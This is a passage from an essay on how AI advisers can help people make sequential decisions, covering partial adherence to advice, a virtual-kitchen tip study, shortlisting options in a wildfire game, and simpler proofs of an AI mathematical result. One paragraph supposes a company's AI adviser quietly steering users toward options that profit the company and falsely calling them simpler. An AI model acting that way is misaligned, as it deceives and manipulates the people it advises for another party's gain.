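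Chess and Go have fixed rules, so a player can list the opponent's replies and estimate the chance of handling each one. A company that cuts its prices can't do this, because its competitors may sue, merge, copy the product or do something nobody has thought of. This uncertainty can also favour a simpler plan, since someone who knows the reason for each step can change the plan when something unexpected happens. That is a good general argument for understanding a plan, but it can't be used to work out how much of the plan's quality to give up for that understanding.

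Games are easy to replay, which makes it possible to estimate human value. Narayanan and colleagues' model, for example, learned from a huge number of games that people had already played. One Asimov Press reader compares choosing a move to aiming at a dartboard. The triple 20 is a good target for an accurate player, but a poor player who aims there will often hit the 1 or the 5 on either side. Anyone can find their own best target by throwing a few hundred darts, but a patient choosing between two operations can't try each one a few hundred times. Even with replay, small differences are hard to detect. Distinguishing an option that works 52% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes about 10,000 attempts at each.

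Stockfish also gains nothing from whichever move a player chooses. A company that sells an AI adviser may want it to keep customers talking or to favour certain products. If a person accepts any option within 5% of the best, such an adviser could steer them towards options that serve the company, at a loss of up to 5% on every decision. The person won't notice if the adviser also supplies the scores. The adviser could also call an option simpler when it is only more profitable for the company. A person who can follow the simpler option is better protected, because they can check it. An adviser's stake in the choice therefore gives people more reason to want a simpler option, but also a reason to distrust what the adviser tells them about which option is simpler.

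### When people follow only part of the advice

In the experiment with 20 club players, the program made the recommended move itself, so nobody could refuse it. Elsewhere people often do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8%. They then work out what an adviser should recommend to people who follow advice only in part. At each step, a person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise acts out of habit:

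actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

Their smallest example could describe a doctor who can continue with a familiar treatment or start a slightly better new one. The new treatment is better only if the doctor also takes a new approach at the next step. If the doctor falls back on old habits there, the patient suffers lasting harm. When each step counts half as much as the one before, the formula gives these returns for recommending the new treatment:

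| Share of the advice that the doctor follows | Total return |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| All | 0.55 |

A doctor who follows 90% of the recommendations does worse than one who ignores them all. If the doctor follows fewer than 95%, the best advice is to stay with the familiar treatment. The reasoning is the same as for human value, except that the danger is that the doctor lapses into habit, not that a player misses a reply.

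Following only part of the advice can also help. In a second version of the example, the old habit works very well after the new first step, but the program did not find this combination. Following half of the advice then returns 0.775, more than following all or none of it. This can happen only when the program's plan isn't the best one.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in some problems, advice designed for people who always follow it can be arbitrarily worse than no advice. They also prove that the ordinary best advice remains best if people follow it often enough, and that this threshold is always below 100%. In a simulated maintenance problem, advice that assumed full adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. It lost nothing once the operator followed at least 88% of the advice. If the operator's habit was to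 repair the machine after it broke, the largest loss was 4.01%. An adviser therefore needs to know how often people ignore its advice and what they do instead.

No people took part in these simulations, and the model doesn't distinguish between refusing advice and failing to carry it out. In practice, persuasion may be enough for someone who refuses, but someone who can't carry out the advice needs a simpler option.

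Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a case with real workers in Alibaba's warehouses. Researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were likely to overrule the program. Workers then deviated 19.3% less, and packing time fell by 4.5%. These gains may have come from giving advice that workers would accept, but the new recommendations may also have been better, since the original program did not account for items that fold.

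### An unpopular tip in a virtual kitchen

In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2026) gave people a single rule as advice. The participants managed a virtual kitchen that had to produce four burgers as fast as possible. Each burger required chopping, cooking and plating, and the workers differed in how fast they did each task.

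In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds. Players then have four rounds with only a sous-chef and a server, who cooks slowly. The best possible time is 34 steps. More than 1,000 people played this version, and each got one of three tips or none:

| Tip | Where it came from | Effect on speed | Perfect play in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server should cook twice | A program looking for the change that would help people most | Fastest, at 37.1 steps on average | 19% |
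| The server should cook once | The tip that earlier players chose most often | Faster than with no tip | Under 1% |
| The sous-chef should plate twice | A program that only tried to match the best strategy | Slower than with no tip | Under 1% |
| None | | | Under 1% |

The players' favourite tip was wrong, but people followed it more often than the correct one. The correct tip was to have the server cook twice, which seemed absurd to people who had just learned to keep the server away from the stove. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Those players also discovered other parts of the best strategy that none of the tips mentioned, such as having the server chop once.

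This complicates the case for simpler options. The most useful tip went against intuition, and players who accepted the more comfortable one almost never reached the best result. The useful tip was simple in another sense, because it was one short rule that players could remember and try out. Bastani and colleagues chose it with scores that assume perfect play afterwards, much like an engine's evaluation, so the method made no allowance for later mistakes. The tip may have worked because people could practise in the same kitchen four times. Bastani and colleagues warn that a person can follow a good tip and still do worse if they handle the later steps badly. The plating tip also shows that one piece of a perfect plan can do harm by itself.

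### Letting people choose from a shortlist

An adviser can also remove the bad options and let the person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who fought a simulated wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread. A trained program scored all the burning tiles, and the player could choose only from those whose scores were close enough to the best.

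The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best tile got 1 and the worst got 0. If the original scores ran from −40 to −20, a margin of 0.1 would allow any tile scoring −22 or better, ignoring a small random adjustment. With a margin of about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the program alone. The score counts tiles that catch fire, so players with help had roughly 30% fewer tiles catch fire than people without it.

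Most of this gain came from the program, which on these figures would have done about 28% better alone than unaided people did. Human choice added the rest, though its contribution may be slightly overstated because Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of margins and reported the best result. Still, people could choose among near-best options without doing worse than the program, which is encouraging for the case for leaving them a choice.

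A chess coach who borrowed this method would need a different margin. If the best move scores +40 centipawns and the worst loses the queen and scores −860, a margin of 0.1 of the gap between them allows moves up to 90 centipawns worse than the best. If the worst move scores −60, the same margin allows a loss of only 10. A fixed limit on the loss in expected score is safer, because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst move is.

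Players in the study also could not ignore the advice by choosing a tile outside the list, whereas a doctor or manager usually could. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy task, and they did not examine whether people picked the options they found easiest to handle. The kitchen and wildfire games also had fixed rules, a score for every option, repeated play and an adviser with nothing to gain. The results show that this kind of help can work in other games, but they provide little evidence about decisions that lack those conditions.

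### Simpler proofs of an AI result

Mathematics has fixed rules too, and computer proof checkers can verify a complete argument even if no person understands it. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the 3-SAT problem. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation shows that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after one of its models found the core algorithm without human input.

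Lance Fortnow (2026), a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could look for a better explanation knowing that the result was true. A chess player studying a strange engine move rarely knows for certain that the move is correct, except in endgames solved by tablebases.

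The simpler proofs are also no weaker than longer ones, because they establish the same theorems, whereas a simpler chess move usually gives up a little strength. The comparison with chess would be closer for someone who wanted to run the new method on a computer, since a method that is easier to understand could also be slower.

The case suggests that a superhuman result can become easier to follow than it was when the machine first produced it. A system may stop at the first argument that works, leaving people to find a shorter one. But we can't tell from one example how often they will succeed, and these proofs were simpler by specialists' standards. Most other people still have to rely on the specialists or the proof checker.
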